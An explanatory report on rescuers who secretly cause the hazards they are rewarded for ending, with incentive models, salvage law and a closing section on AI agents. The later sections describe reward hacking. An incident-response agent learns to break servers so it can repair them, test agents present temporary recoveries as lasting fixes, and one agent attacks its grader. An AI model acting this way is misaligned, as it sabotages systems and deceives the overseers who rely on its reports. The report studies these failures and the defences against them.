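# When Rescuers Cause the Danger: Incentives, Detection and the Case of AI Agents

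## What manufactured danger is and what makes it possible

A warehouse owner pays his night guard a wage, plus a bonus for every break-in the guard stops. For several months no one tries to break in, and the guard earns only the wage. Then he tells a cousin which door will be open on Thursday, shouts when the cousin comes through it, chases him off and collects the bonus. The owner receives a report of an attempted burglary, and the guard seems worth the money.

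The guard is invented, but people in real jobs have done much the same. Firefighters have lit fires, hospital staff have caused cardiac arrests, caregivers have made children ill, and security firms have attacked prospective clients. Manufactured danger is a real hazard or harm that someone secretly causes, expecting a reward for ending it. This rescue reward may be money, praise, status or a score.

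The hazard must be real. A guard who reports burglars who never came has fabricated a danger, which cheats the owner but doesn't put the warehouse at risk. The cause must be secret, at least from whoever gives the reward. The person must also expect a reward for the rescue, which excludes a firefighter who starts a blaze by accident and then helps put it out. The rescue doesn't have to succeed. A nurse who stops a patient's heart and then attempts resuscitation has manufactured a danger even if the patient dies.

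### From neglect to sabotage

The guard had milder options. He could have skipped the round that would have revealed a rotten window frame. He could have heard someone trying the gate and waited until the thief was inside, to have a better story to tell. He could have described two boys with a torch as a gang, or snapped a padlock himself and reported burglars. Neglecting prevention, letting a small problem grow, exaggerating it, fabricating it and causing it are listed here roughly from least to most serious, from poor work to fraud and sabotage. This order does not always match the damage done, since a fire that a crew leaves to grow for ten minutes can destroy more than an invented alarm.

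The mildest cases don't require anyone to want a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. Later work disputes this picture of voters. A policy brief, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, draws on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor and reports that legislators typically underestimate the public's interest in preparation. If so, the neglect of preparedness comes partly from legislators misjudging voters, but legislators who misjudge them will still underspend. Companies have the same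 problem, as Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe in an article on process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

Some examples of the more serious conduct come from offices. In November 2007 Nathan Bennett, a business professor at Georgia Tech, described in the *Harvard Business Review* what he called "Munchausen at Work", after the disorder in which people feign illness to get care and attention. CBS News' *Identifying the Munchausen Employee* summarises his examples, including an employee who causes a supply shortage and then takes credit for ending it. The police trade site Police1 adds a colleague who withholds information or help from teammates so that he can solve the problem himself, and another who invents a problem. Two cases in the ABA Journal's *New Management Problem*, taken from the *Wall Street Journal*, show how close fabricating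 a problem can be to causing one. A plant manager spread false rumours of layoffs and then told his workers that he had saved their jobs. Another man falsely told two women he worked with that each was undermining the other, then called a meeting with their boss to improve their collaboration. His stories could have caused real mistrust between them.

These are anecdotes, and Bennett offered no count. He thought the behaviour infrequent, though he also wrote that most experienced managers had met it.

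### Four conditions

The guard's scheme needs four things, and it is worth asking of every real case whether they were all there.

To manufacture danger, a rescuer has to be able to influence the hazard, as a guard with keys can by letting a burglar in. A weather forecaster who wins praise for warning of storms can't cause one. Someone also has to count or admire rescues. If the owner paid the guard the same wage for a quiet year as for a year of thwarted burglaries, the guard would gain nothing by staging a burglary.

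The cause has to be hard to see. Break-ins happen anyway, so a staged one looks like the rest. The same is true of fires in dry woodland and cardiac arrests in intensive care. Finally, whoever rewards the rescue has to do so without checking it. These two conditions are separate, because an obvious cause can go unnoticed if nobody looks, and an honest investigator can look hard for a hidden one and find nothing. A camera over the side door on Thursday night would have exposed the guard, but only if the owner had watched the recording.

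Checking is hard when the reward is for harm averted, because the owner needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the guard. If the guard arranged the break-in, there would have been no burglar without him. An owner who takes the break-in as given will instead assume that the burglar would have got away with the stock, and will credit the guard with preventing a theft that the guard himself set in motion.

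The four conditions describe an opportunity and a temptation, but most people who have both do nothing wrong. The conditions may not all be necessary, since a rescuer who craves admiration may act even where checks are good, and be caught as a result. How much each condition matters is an empirical question.

### Moral hazard, extortion, entrapment and drills

Moral hazard is economists' term for the tendency of insurance against a loss to weaken the incentive to prevent the loss or limit its cost. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) sets out this modern use. For example, a shopkeeper with good fire cover may stop checking the wiring. Unlike the guard, who wants the break-in, the shopkeeper does not want a fire, but he minds one less because someone else will bear the cost.

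The two ideas do share a root. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the broader phrase "hidden action", which Grignon, Hurley and colleagues explain in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* as an action that affects the odds of an outcome for the principal (here the owner) and that the principal cannot observe. Manufactured danger fits that definition, but the standard remedy for moral hazard can make it worse. A Macmillan textbook chapter advises giving people whose conduct others cannot verify a personal stake in the outcome, so that they have a reason to make an effort. The guard's bonus is such a stake, but the owner has tied it to the wrong event.

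Baker's history also gives a reason to be cautious about inferring behaviour from incentives. Nineteenth-century fire insurers used "moral hazard" to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation, and they refused to insure people they suspected of it. Modern economists kept only the temptation, and Baker argues that their conventional accounts exaggerate how strongly real insurance changes conduct. Evidence on this can be scarce, and Grignon and colleagues cite a 2000 review that found only four empirical studies of whether health insurance makes people take less care to stay well.

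Extortion differs from manufactured danger because the victim knows about the threat. The Hobbs Act jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, defines extortion as getting a person to consent to part with property through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear. A shopkeeper who pays the local gang has to know there is a gang to fear, but the warehouse owner knows of no threat from his guard and is grateful to him.

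In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and also sells protection against it. A legitimate protector supplies protection that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears. This distinction does not depend on what the customer knows, so the guard is a racketeer by Tilly's test, though not an extortionist under the jury instruction. Control over the danger, in Tilly's sense, is the same as the guard's power to influence the hazard. Tilly applied the distinction to governments, which he thought often stimulate or invent the threats of war from which they offer protection. He wrote that his essay brought "no evidence worthy of the name", and this report uses it only for its definition.

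Police entrapment comes closer, since the officer helps bring about the crime that he then solves. *The Concept of Entrapment* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2017) defines it by five conditions: an officer, or someone acting for one, plans for a target to commit an act; the act is a crime; the officer gets the target to commit it by soliciting, persuading or inciting him; he intends the act to be traceable to the target through evidence; and he intends to enable himself or someone else to prosecute or expose the target for it. The paper then extends the idea to private persons. The entrapper therefore wants evidence against the target, while someone who manufactures danger wants to leave no evidence of his own role.

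An act can be both entrapment and manufactured danger, as it would have been if the guard had talked a stranger into the burglary and handed him to the police for the bonus. If he had only left the door open and waited for a passing thief, he would still have manufactured the danger, but it would not have been entrapment on Hill and colleagues' account, because he would have offered an opportunity without encouraging anyone to take it.

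A drill also stages an emergency on purpose. Everyone knows about an announced drill. In an unannounced one, the staff may believe for ten minutes that the building is on fire, but the people who run the building know it isn't and have written that down beforehand. What the guard did on Thursday would likewise have been a test of the alarm if he had told the owner beforehand. Software testers do the same with a seeded fault, a defect they introduce deliberately to see who or what finds it. They record its true cause in advance and get no reward for fixing it.

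### Money and praise

In two of the best-known cases, the rescuers stood to gain different things. A volunteer fire crew in Sicily earned hourly pay for attending emergencies. The German nurse Niels Högel, who injected patients with drugs that stopped their hearts, wanted colleagues to admire how he revived them.

Money is easier to prove as a motive than praise. Payments follow rules and leave records, so an investigator can check when a payment began, who qualified for it and whether emergencies rose only among those people. An employer can also change the rule and see what happens. Praise has no start date, and a hospital cannot stop its staff from admiring a colleague as an experiment, so the case for a praise motive usually rests on confessions, colleagues' testimony and the culprit's repeated presence at emergencies. The press often says such people have "hero syndrome", which is not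 a recognised diagnosis. Someone can also have both motives. A firefighter paid by the hour may enjoy the praise too, and a court that finds a financial motive may not look for another.

### When the rescuer is a machine

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, to complete a task. An incident-response agent diagnoses and repairs failures in running computer systems, for example by reading the logs, restarting a service or undoing a faulty change. Developers often train agents by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, and a program or a human judge scores each attempt. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone having to show the system how to score well.

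That freedom makes the method useful, but it also allows reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, explained the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The second robot is in the night guard's position, and it can earn the reward again with each new mess. Researchers still use the example ten years later, as in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), but it is a thought experiment, not an observed case.

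*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two broad, overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the agent scores well through behaviour that the rule allows. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. The mess-making robot is an example of the first kind. The messes it cleans up are real, so debugging won't help, and the designers have to change what they reward.

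A general rate of reward hacking is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would cause the faults they repair. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests of language models fail, warns against pooling distinct mechanisms into one figure. On one benchmark it reports, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a related model given further training by reward, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family about what such training can do. The loopholes concerned the use of software tools, and the figures do not measure sabotage.

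*Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, comes closer to the subject. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed the agents' behaviour afterwards and graded how suspicious it was. The more serious grades covered strategies for passing the checks without making the intended repair, such as deliberately presenting a temporary recovery as a lasting fix. That is shoddy work with a false report rather than manufactured danger, since the agent did not cause the original failure. In an earlier version of one task, an agent attacked the grading system itself by finding a way to run its own commands on the machine that did the grading.

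The definition needs one adjustment for AI agents. A guard expects his bonus, but it is unclear what, if anything, an agent expects. It is enough to ask whether the agent causes the fault because doing so raises its score, or because training on such scores has made the behaviour more likely. The four conditions mostly carry over. An agent with permission to change a live system can break it as well as fix it. Companies readily count resolved incidents. Large systems fail often enough on their own to hide an extra failure, and an automatic scorer checks only what its makers thought to check. The agent may differ most from the guard in secrecy, because software can record every command it gives. But those records help only if someone reads them, and an agent with wide enough permissions might alter them.

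### Why every count is incomplete

When manufactured danger goes undetected, it is recorded as a rescue. The owner's files list the burglary as one the guard prevented, and anyone who later counts prevented burglaries will include it. Known cases disproportionately involve people who were careless, acted repeatedly, or had a suspicious colleague. The man who set his two co-workers against each other failed because the women compared notes, and no one can say how many others picked colleagues who never did. Innocent people can also come under suspicion, since a run of bad luck around one nurse can look like guilt, and courts have convicted people on little more.

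No single kind of evidence solves this problem. Formal models show what a rational rescuer would do under a given payment rule, but not whether anyone does it. Case records and court judgments establish that particular people did, but not how common it is. Hidden cameras in hospitals have caught caregivers in the act, but only those whom doctors already suspected. Studies of payment changes can show that emergencies rise or fall with the reward, even when no culprit is found. Statistical comparisons can cast suspicion on a person around whom emergencies cluster, sometimes wrongly. Unlike fire chiefs or hospitals, people testing AI agents can plant the fault themselves, keep a complete record and repeat the same scenario a thousand times. However, an agent may behave differently at work than it does in the test.

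## Economic and legal models of paying rescuers

Before he opens the door on Thursday, the night guard can compare what he expects to gain from a staged break-in with what he expects it to cost him. A self-interested rescuer manufactures danger when

sR > c + dP + h

R is the reward for a successful rescue and s is the chance that the rescue succeeds, so the rescuer can expect sR on average. He weighs this against c, the cost of causing and ending the danger; d, the chance that someone detects the scheme; P, the penalty if they do; and h, the weight he gives to the victim's harm, in money.

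The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968, with loot in place of the rescue reward. The model is crude because it treats a 5% chance of losing $8,000 as equal to a certain loss of $400, which most people would not, and because it covers only one staged emergency at a time.

### The guard's sums

All the figures here are invented. The guard's bonus is $1,000, and he has an 80% chance of chasing his cousin off. The scheme costs him $100, mostly the cousin's cut. There is a 5% chance that the owner finds out, and losing his job and paying a fine would then cost the guard $8,000 in total. He would also feel bad about the owner's losses, which is equivalent to losing $200.

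His expected reward is $800 and his expected costs are $100 + $400 + $200 = $700, so he expects to gain $100 and goes ahead. For each term, the table gives the value that would reduce this gain to zero if the other terms stayed the same.

| Term | Starting value | The scheme stops paying at |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, R | $1,000 | $875 or less |
| Chance of success, s | 80% | 70% or less |
| Cost, c | $100 | $200 or more |
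| Chance of detection, d | 5% | 6.25% or more |
| Penalty, P | $8,000 | $10,000 or more |
| Weight on the victim's harm, h | $200 | $300 or more |

A slightly better chance of detection is enough to stop the guard, but only because the penalty is large. If the owner could only dismiss him from a job that would cost him $500 to replace, the owner would have to catch him every time. One way to raise the penalty is to pay a higher basic wage. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* recounts a 1974 proposal by Becker and George Stigler to overpay law enforcement officials, so that a corrupt one has more to lose from dismissal. A higher wage gives the guard more to lose without changing R, whereas a bigger bonus raises R.

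A rescuer is probably more likely to succeed in a staged emergency than in a real one. A guard who arranges a break-in knows which door will open, when, and who will come through it. If he stopped half of real burglars and nine in ten of those he arranged, he would earn a higher average bonus per break-in from the staged ones. Training that makes him a better guard also makes the scheme more attractive, if nothing else changes.

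The more often a guard stages break-ins, the more likely he is to be caught. If each one carries a separate 5% chance of detection, a guard who stops after the first has a 95% chance of getting away with it, but the chance that the owner will have caught him by the fourteenth is just over 50%.

### Where the victim's loss comes in

The owner's loss affects the guard's decision only through h. Suppose a staged break-in costs the owner $4,000 on average, including broken doors and the stock the cousin sometimes gets away with. An h of $200 means the guard counts each dollar of that loss as five cents. He would stop only if he counted it as at least seven and a half cents. If he counts it as nothing, he will open the door of a warehouse full of vaccines as readily as one full of cardboard.

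His weight on the harm also depends on how much harm he expects. A rescuer who is sure he can put the fire out in five minutes expects to do little damage, so his h may be small even if he is fairly considerate. The same confidence raises his estimate of s. Overconfidence therefore makes h too small and s too large, and the victim suffers the resulting harm.

### Paying for the attempt

Now suppose the owner pays for any attempt to stop a burglar, successful or not. The left side of the inequality becomes R. At the old bonus of $1,000, the guard's expected gain rises from $100 to $300.

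The owner might cut the payment for trying to $800 so that, at an 80% success rate, he spends the same on average as before. The guard's gain on Thursday is then also the same. But to a clumsier guard with a 30% chance of success, a $1,000 bonus for success is worth only $300 on average, so he leaves the door shut. He gets the $800 for trying even if he fails, so if his other terms are the same, he now has a reason to open the door, and the owner is paying for staged emergencies that will probably end in a real theft.

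Paying for attempts also makes the scheme easier to carry out, because the guard only has to be seen trying. Praise often rewards attempts too. Colleagues may admire a nurse who tried hard to revive a patient even when the patient dies.

There are still good reasons to pay for attempts. Many honest rescues fail through no fault of the rescuer, and some emergencies are so unpromising that nobody would take them on for only a share of what is saved.

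### Prevention as the unpaid task

Besides catching burglars, the guard is supposed to check the locks, replace dead bulbs and report the rotten window frame, but he gets no bonus for these other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of this problem. They wanted to explain their observation that employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage, even though economic theory at the time recommended performance pay, limited mainly by workers' dislike of risk.

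In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some better than others. The employer pays a wage plus a bonus tied to the measured results. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task by weighing the pay against the burden of the work. If more effort on one task makes effort on another more burdensome, a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second.

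For two tasks, one of which the employer cannot measure at all, the model gives a simple answer when the worker does not mind risk. The best bonus per unit of effort on the measured task is

B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. A worker who dislikes risk should get a smaller bonus still, because luck affects the results.

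In another invented example, an extra hour spent watching the gate to catch burglars is worth $30 to the owner, and an extra hour spent checking locks to prevent burglaries is worth $60. If each extra hour of watching the gate takes a quarter of an hour from checking locks, the best bonus for catching burglars is $15 an hour. If it takes half an hour, the best bonus is zero. If it takes more than half an hour, the owner would do better to charge the guard for catching burglars than to pay him for it.

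Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure output well and the worker responds strongly to bonuses. This happens, for example, when the unmeasured task is indispensable and the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The second condition matters because a guard who works only for bonuses will neither check the locks nor chase anyone on a flat wage.

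Rescue is a worse case than the one they modelled. Their worker neglects the unmeasured task because it takes effort away from the paid one. The guard has a further reason to neglect prevention, since every lock he repairs may cost him a future bonus. He can also make prevention worse than it would have been without him by leaving a door open, which the model does not allow for.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also used their model to recommend grouping tasks that are easy to measure into one job and tasks that are hard to measure into another. A city does this when it employs fire inspectors separately from its fire crews. The inspectors lose nothing when fires become rarer. This separation protects prevention from neglect, but it does not stop a firefighter from lighting a fire.

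Politicians also divide their effort between preparedness and relief, with votes as the bonus. If Healy and Malhotra are right that relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't, a president has a reason to neglect the levees. He cannot cause a hurricane, so the incentive can lead him only to neglect, but it can lead a rescuer who controls the hazard to commit sabotage.

### How the law pays rescuers

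Lawmakers can encourage rescue by rewarding people who do it or by punishing people who don't. The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner found drawbacks to both approaches in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978). If victims must pay their rescuers, people may spend too much on avoiding danger. If the law punishes bystanders who fail to help, good swimmers may avoid beaches.

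They also thought that many people rescue strangers out of altruism or for recognition, and that legal incentives could displace these motives. But altruism has limits. In *Altruism in Law and Economics*, Landes and Posner noted that the law rewards professional rescuers on land, normally doctors, and rescuers at sea. In both cases a rescue is likely to cost so much that few would attempt it without expecting payment.

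The common law, the tradition of England and the United States, generally imposed no duty to rescue a stranger and almost never rewarded anyone who did. In *Waiting for Rescue* (1986), the legal scholar Saul Levmore argued that these two omissions balanced each other. A duty alone would burden anyone who happened to be near a person in trouble, so legal systems that introduce penalties for not rescuing often introduce rewards as well. In the exceptional cases he examined where American courts did impose a duty, a single person could have prevented a serious loss with little effort and had no reason to think anyone else would step in.

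De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci attribute the pattern to what the lawmaker knows. Anyone can see who should throw a rope to a drowning swimmer, so France, Germany and a few American states punish people who refuse an easy and safe rescue. It is much harder to say in advance which of several ships should go to a sinking freighter, or which part of the cargo its crew should save. A penalty would therefore fall on many captains who could not reasonably have helped, whereas a reward leaves the decision to whoever is best placed to make it.

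A duty to rescue gives no one a reason to create danger, because a rescuer who fulfills it only avoids a penalty. On De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's account, the law offers rewards mainly in complicated emergencies, where lawmakers know least about what should happen. A hidden cause is also hardest to detect in those emergencies.

Lost property raises a similar difficulty. A reward for returning a lost dog can also go to someone who took it from the garden. Many American states have estray statutes, which let a finder keep unclaimed property after following a set procedure. According to De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, one purpose of the procedure is to distinguish honest finders from thieves. Hittite law, in ancient Anatolia, required owners to reward anyone who returned lost utensils and treated a finder who kept them as a thief.

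Rescuers of human life on land have usually had a weaker claim to payment than salvors, who save ships and cargo. *Restitution and the Rescue of Life* argues that English and Canadian law should let these rescuers recover something, within careful limits. Such limits have had much longer to develop in salvage law.

### Salvage at sea

A salvor traditionally works on the principle of "no cure, no pay", which in the inequality means a reward only for success. The *International Convention on Salvage* (1989) keeps this as its general rule in Article 12, which gives a right to a reward when the operation has had a useful result and, with some exceptions, no payment when it has not. Article 13 lists what a court or arbitrator should consider when setting the amount, including the value of the property saved, the salvor's skill, costs and risks, and the seriousness of the danger. The reward cannot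 exceed the value of the property saved.

Including danger makes sense because a ship about to hit rocks needs a braver salvor than one drifting in calm water. It also means a salvor might earn more if the danger grew before he dealt with it.

Article 18 allows a court to withhold all or part of a salvor's payment to the extent that his own carelessness or other fault created the need for the salvage or made the job harder. A court can do the same if he behaved fraudulently or dishonestly. A tug that carelessly rams a freighter and then tows it to port can lose its reward, and so can a salvor who causes no accident but lets one get worse. The court doesn't need proof of what the salvor intended. The penalty is discretionary, however, since the article says that a salvor "may be deprived" of payment.

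Losing the reward is also a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose the guard worked under Article 18 and faced no fine or dismissal. His expected reward would be $800 multiplied by the chance that no one detects him, and he would weigh it against only his $100 cost and the $200 he puts on the owner's harm. Staging break-ins would be worthwhile for him unless the owner detected at least 62.5% of them, compared with 6.25% when he also faced the fine and dismissal. Forfeiture leaves the cheat roughly where he started, so other laws have to provide the punishment.

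Article 17 may do more to prevent the problem. It allows no payment for services that merely fulfil a contract made before the danger arose. A company already under contract to escort a tanker, for example, cannot claim a salvage reward for doing so. Many of the people best placed to cause an emergency are already under contract when it begins, so the rule denies them the reward. The guard would also get no reward under this rule, because he is already paid to stop burglars.

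Other articles give the owner some protection while the emergency lasts. An owner or captain can expressly refuse help, and if the refusal is reasonable, the salvor earns nothing by carrying on. A court can change an unfair contract that someone signed under the influence of danger. These rules help against a salvor who exploits an emergency, whether or not he caused it, but they help less when the owner benefits. Article 12 allows a reward even where both ships have the same owner, and cargo owners normally pay part of it. An owner whose second ship rescues his first could therefore collect money from the cargo owners, so the rule on fault is useful here too.

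The Convention also had to deal with the weakness of paying only for success. Under the earlier convention of 1910, a salvor who towed a leaking tanker away from a vulnerable coast and then lost the ship earned nothing, according to *International Convention on Salvage* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Salvors therefore had little reason to attempt a rescue with a slim chance of success, even if it might prevent a disastrous spill.

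Article 14 of the 1989 text therefore pays for effort when a ship or its cargo threatens the environment. A salvor whose ordinary reward falls short can claim his expenses, including a fair rate for equipment and staff. If he prevents or limits the damage, a court can increase that payment by up to 30%, or by up to 100% if it thinks this fair. A salvor who spends $1 million and fails would receive $1 million. One who keeps the oil off the beaches could ordinarily receive up to $1.3 million, or up to $2 million if the court allows the larger increase. A negligent salvor can lose some or all of the payment.

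It matters that a failed rescuer is paid only his expenses. If the clumsy guard, with his 30% chance of success, gets the $1,000 bonus when he succeeds and his $100 costs when he fails, his expected profit before penalty and conscience is $270, well short of the $600 he needs. The flat $800 for trying would have given him $700. Refunding expenses keeps an honest rescuer from losing money on a difficult rescue without letting a dishonest one profit from failing. This works only if someone audits the bills, because a salvor who pads his expenses can profit even when he fails.

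The Convention is good evidence that experienced maritime lawyers thought it worth having a rule on salvors' own fault, but it doesn't show how often salvors cause wrecks.

### Why most rescuers never do it

Millions of people are rewarded for rescues and have the access and skills to cause emergencies, but hardly any of them seem to cause the ones they attend. A model that assumes anyone would burn down a house for a large enough bonus therefore seems to describe firefighters poorly.

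Most people probably have a very large h, but this explanation is hard to test because no one can observe h directly. If we infer a guard's h only from whether he behaves honestly, no behaviour could count against the model. He may also behave honestly out of fear. From the outside, a guard who would never consider letting a burglar in looks the same as one who considered it and noticed the camera.

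A change in detection or payment can help distinguish the two. If the camera breaks and everyone knows it, a rise in break-ins would suggest that fear had been keeping some guards honest. Similarly, if every rescuer's h were far above any likely reward, changing the payment would not affect the number of emergencies. Researchers have observed some changes of this kind, which a later section describes.

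Payment can have a strong effect on the number of offenders even when most people have a very large h. Imagine 1,000 guards who face the same invented figures as before, so that anyone with an h below $300 will stage a break-in. Of these guards, 990 would not do it even for $50,000. The other ten have h values of $50, $150, $250 and so on up to $950, so three of them stage break-ins. If the bonus doubles to $2,000, the threshold rises to $1,100 and all ten do. The number of offenders has more than tripled, but a study of typical guards would show no effect because the other 990 still would not stage a break-in.

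Even the original three guards could cause a large share of the break-ins. If each stages ten a year, and the thousand warehouses suffer 100 real ones between them, the three guards account for almost a quarter of the total. A large h in nearly everyone explains why offenders are rare, but the emergencies they stage may still be common.

The reward may also affect h. Landes and Posner worry that legal incentives displace better motives. By the same reasoning, a volunteer who begins to think of rescue as a source of income might come to care less about the people he rescues. Higher pay could also attract recruits who cared less to begin with. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci are sceptical of the displacement argument, which they say could be used against legal rules in general. They add that it does not explain why many countries impose a duty to rescue. Their objection concerns the choice of legal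 rules and does not settle whether a bonus would change a particular fire crew's attitude.

Offenders may be rare because few people have an unusually large R, the value a rescuer places on the reward, and not because of conscience. Most nurses may enjoy a colleague's admiration without wanting it badly, while a few want it so much that no ordinary penalty outweighs it. In that case, cutting a bonus would do nothing to stop them. To find out which explanation fits, an employer has to look at how offenders behaved and what they stood to gain.

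## Why a reward for fixing problems can teach a machine to cause them

Most guards leave the warehouse door shut because they care about the owner or fear getting caught. A machine that learns only from a score has neither reason unless its designers build one in, so the designers need to be sure that causing trouble does not raise the score.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, showed how easily a reward for cleaning can lead a machine to make a mess. They imagined a machine that vacuums a dirty floor and suggested judging it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that a clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. They added that the owner really wants a clean floor, but that this is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt.

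In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the machine dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. The textbook suggests awarding one point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. Its general advice is to score the condition the owner wants, here a clean floor, rather than the behaviour he expects to produce it.

The office robot that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 has the same fault. It makes messes in order to clean them up. They expected such behaviour to persist, since an agent that has found an easy way to earn high reward has no reason to stop. They also warned that designers can often miss this behaviour in a larger system.

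### The loop, step by step

Suppose an incident-response agent looks after one server, which is either healthy or failed. The agent can wait, break the server or repair it, and it receives a numerical reward after each action. Resolving an incident adds 10 to the reward, each break or repair subtracts 1, and waiting changes nothing.

1. The server is healthy. The agent breaks it, which costs 1.
2. The server has failed. The agent repairs it, which earns 10 and costs 1.
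3. The server is healthy again, the agent is 8 points better off, and it can start over.

If the server never fails on its own, an agent that leaves it alone earns 0. An agent that repeats the loop a hundred times earns 800, and its record shows a hundred resolved incidents. The loop increases the agent's total reward whenever the bonus is larger than the combined penalty for the two actions.

Designers usually discount later rewards, which means making them count for less. They multiply a reward one step away by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and a reward two steps away by γ². With γ = 0.9, breaking and then repairing the server is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Discounting would make the loop unprofitable only if γ were below about 0.11, and an agent that discounted so heavily would be little use for any repair that took several steps.

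The agent can learn this without any concept of sabotage. Early in training it tries actions more or less at random, and sometimes it happens to apply a faulty setting and then undo it, which earns the reward. Training credits some of that reward to the faulty setting, correctly, because without it there would have been nothing to repair. The agent then becomes more likely to apply faulty settings to healthy servers. It can learn this only if its training environment lets it break things and keeps running afterwards.

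Agents have found similar loops in video games. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. In the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let these shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. This is similar to a rescuer letting a problem return, though the agents were not protecting anyone.

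One crude defence is to cap the reward, though Amodei and colleagues point out that designers may need to cap the total, not just the reward at each step. A limit of 10 points per incident would not help here, because each round of the loop already stays within it. With a limit of 50 points in total, the agent would earn nothing for staging a sixth incident, but it would also have no reason to repair a sixth real one.

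### Charging for the damage

A better remedy came out of a problem with a simulated bicycle. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm gave a learning agent extra reward in 1998 for making progress towards a goal, a technique called "shaping". The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward for progress over and over instead of reaching the goal.

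In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell, the last of them the textbook's co-author, published a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number, Φ (phi), called its potential. Here Φ measures how safe the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a safe server has a potential of 10, a server in danger has a potential of 0, and γ is again 0.9. The table compares two ways of spending two steps, counting only the extra reward.

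| | First step | Second step, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break, then repair | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0) = 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Stay safe | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 10) = −0.9 | −1.9 |

The agent loses 10 when the server fails and gains 9 when it repairs the server, so it gains nothing by breaking the server and then fixing it. The totals for doing this and for leaving the server alone are both negative because discounting makes a safe server tomorrow worth less than a safe server today, but only their difference matters. When each action also reduces the reward by 1, leaving the server alone is better.

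The totals match because the potential of the state in the middle cancels out. For a journey from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The agent receives γΦ(s₁) on arriving at s₁ and gives back the same amount on leaving. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states that, in general, shaping adds γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) over T steps, whatever happens in between. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, and if the task goes on indefinitely, discounting shrinks the end term to zero. Shaping then adds the same amount to every way of behaving, so it cannot change which one is best.

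The rule penalizes the agent for the failure, whoever caused it. The night guard's employer had to catch him to punish him, but this rule requires only an accurate measure of how safe the server is.

### What the remedy leaves unsolved

Shaping does not help if the designer keeps the original bonus for repairs. Breaking and repairing the server then earns the original 7.1 plus −1.9 from shaping, for a total of 5.2, while waiting earns −1.9. Breaking and repairing is still 7.1 better than waiting. If sabotage was the best policy under the old reward, it is guaranteed to remain the best after shaping is added.

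Something else therefore has to replace the bonus, because shaping alone gives an agent no lasting reason to repair anything. An agent that repairs a failed server gains 9, then loses 1 at every later step while the server stays safe. After discounting, those losses total 9, so the agent ends up with 0, the same as if it had left the server broken.

The textbook's clean-floor rule can fill the gap. Suppose the agent earns 2 points for each step that ends with a healthy server, and still loses 1 point each time it breaks or repairs one. Over two steps, leaving a healthy server alone earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points, while breaking and then repairing it earns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. If the server fails by itself, repairing it still earns more than leaving it broken. The designer can then use shaping for its original purpose, helping the agent learn faster.

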